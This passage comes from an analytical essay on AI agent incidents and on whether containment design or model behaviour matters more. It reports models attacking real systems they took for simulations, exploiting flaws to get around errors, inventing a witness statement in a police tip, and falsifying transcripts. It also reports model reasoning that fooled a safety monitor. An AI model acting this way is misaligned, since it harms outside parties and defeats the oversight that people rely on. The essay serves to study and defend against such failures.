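The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so a list of permitted targets in the prompt would probably have helped. The internal research model's decision to stop seems to have been luck, since it backed away in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

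These experiments can't settle what a model believes, and Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. But the change of view is more credible because a company that sells the model would have been more comfortable blaming a contractor's configuration error.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, involved no configuration error. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and disabled its cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorized actions on the live internet without escaping containment. The institute found no resulting harm.

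### Smaller incidents on ordinary websites

In all these tests, the model was instructed to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. On October 9, it disclosed milder cases from less hostile tasks, including the false police tip. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server, and exploited it to run the calculation anyway. Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the fee, once in a test and once while working for an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of reporting that it can't finish.

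At least one case looks like an honest mistake. A tester asked Haiku 4.5 to complete a form but stop before the final submission, and it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A program that blocked the final request would have prevented the submissions, while better motives would not have.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. Anthropic also tested its updated tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since the developers already knew what the tools had to catch.

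### Whether the boundary or the behaviour matters more

| Incident | Boundary that was missing or open | Behaviour that the harm also required |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolation between the agents, and from the internet, failed | Agents tried to cheat on impossible tasks and joined an attack outside their scope |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | The internet connection was open by mistake | The model disregarded evidence that its targets were real |
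| Opus 4.7 | The connection was open, and the prompt had no list of permitted targets | The model assumed that it could attack a real company |
| Internal research model | The connection was open by mistake | The model decided that the internet was a replica |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The connection was open, and the model couldn't abort | The model never questioned its authority to attack |
| UK institute's test | Researchers had opened the network on purpose | The model took actions that nobody had authorized |
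| Police tip | No rule covered the submission of forms | The model invented a witness's statement |

In almost every case, the incident needed both an open boundary and a bad action, so asking which of them mainly caused it is a little like asking whether a fire was mainly due to the oxygen or the spark. A more useful question is which one an operator can reduce more reliably. Let o be the probability that a boundary is open during a run, and h the probability that the model then does something harmful. The risk is

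o × h

and halving either number halves it.

For the connections left open by mistake, reducing o looks much easier. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Newer training has reduced h by less. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The real rates are probably lower, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the exercise was a simulation. Even so, a correctly configured network would protect an outside company more dependably than a model that misbehaves a third as often.

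At Hugging Face, o and h weren't separate, because the agents opened the boundary themselves and their persistence raised both. To test the effect of training, Anthropic ran models in a simplified simulation of that attack, with deliberately easy exploits. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs. The environment was the same for every model, so the difference must have come from the model.

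Design therefore seems to contribute more when a gap is accidental and the agent isn't looking for it. The claim that safety is mainly a matter of design is much less convincing when the agent has the skill and motive to open gaps. The airline agent, with nine authorized actions and a payment key for one card, is mostly in the first situation. A coding agent with a terminal, an internet connection and an impossible assignment is closer to the second.

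### When layers fail together

Defenders of system design have a good reply to all this. No single layer has to be perfect if several layers fail independently. If three layers each fail in one run out of 20, all three fail together in only one run out of 8,000. But the general formula is

P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails) × P(C fails | A and B fail)

and the second and third terms can be far higher than one in 20. Suppose that one run in 500 has a fault that disables all three layers at once. They then fail together in about one run in 470, or 17 times as often, although each layer tested by itself looks almost as reliable as before.

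The incidents show that a single decision or error can remove or weaken more than one layer. Anthropic switched off its classifiers and monitoring for the hacking exercises because they would have flagged the exercises. That left the network's isolation and the model's judgement, and the configuration error weakened both. It opened the connection and made the prompt false, and the false prompt gave the model a reason to dismiss what it saw.

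Layers can also share misleading evidence. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the references to a simulation in that reasoning misled the monitor too. Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm. An operator could run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

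An agent may also be able to edit the evidence that a monitor relies on, in which case the monitor isn't independent of the agent. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. The falsifications seem to have been tests that were easy to notice, and METR did not find that agents had altered the original records.

Many copies of one agent are not very independent of each other either. If 1,200 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a gap in their isolation, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Only 1.2 agents would get through on average if they couldn't communicate, but if they can, one discovery may be enough for all of them to get through. One of the METR investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had expected a single original agent or a deliberate multi-agent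 set-up, not 1,200 separate agents that had organized themselves.

Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information and the agent can't write to any of it. For example, a persuasive message might mislead the airline's model but not its charging rule. But if the fare table is wrong, both will accept the wrong price. The passenger might still notice it on the summary she has to confirm.

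### How the laboratories divide the work

OpenAI and Anthropic now attribute their incidents to the models as well as to the security around them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* organizes the company's response around security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

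According to Anthropic's September assessment, secure infrastructure is necessary but will sometimes fail, and Claude should still behave well when it does. The assessment also shows how hard it is to rely on the model. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal problems this severe. Anthropic had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

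Training involves the same trade between safety and usefulness as a policy engine. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers trained a half-trained version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. Its median score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

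A safety case could make this division of labour easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For Anthropic's exercises, it would have had to include the claim that the models couldn't reach the internet, evidence that somebody had tried to connect and failed, and an account of what protected outsiders if the claim turned out to be false. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) warned early against treating AI like an ordinary product, and the incidents support it in one respect. The worst of them happened during testing, so a safety case written only for the release would have come too late.

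The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on evaluation before deployment and more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors, in an October 26 filing for its planned share sale, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Anthropic also said in the filing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved, which is another reason not to count a second model as a fully independent layer.

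An alarm also helps only if someone responds to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Philadelphia police called it unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to find and report the false tip. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

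David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in October, thinks the companies need to change their culture as well as their rules. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees, arguing that people determined to get around a rule will find a way. Culture is the part of Leveson's account that a harness can't supply. If the airline's policy engine logs forty refused charges in one night, the protection depends on whether someone reads the log in the morning and has the authority to switch the agent off.
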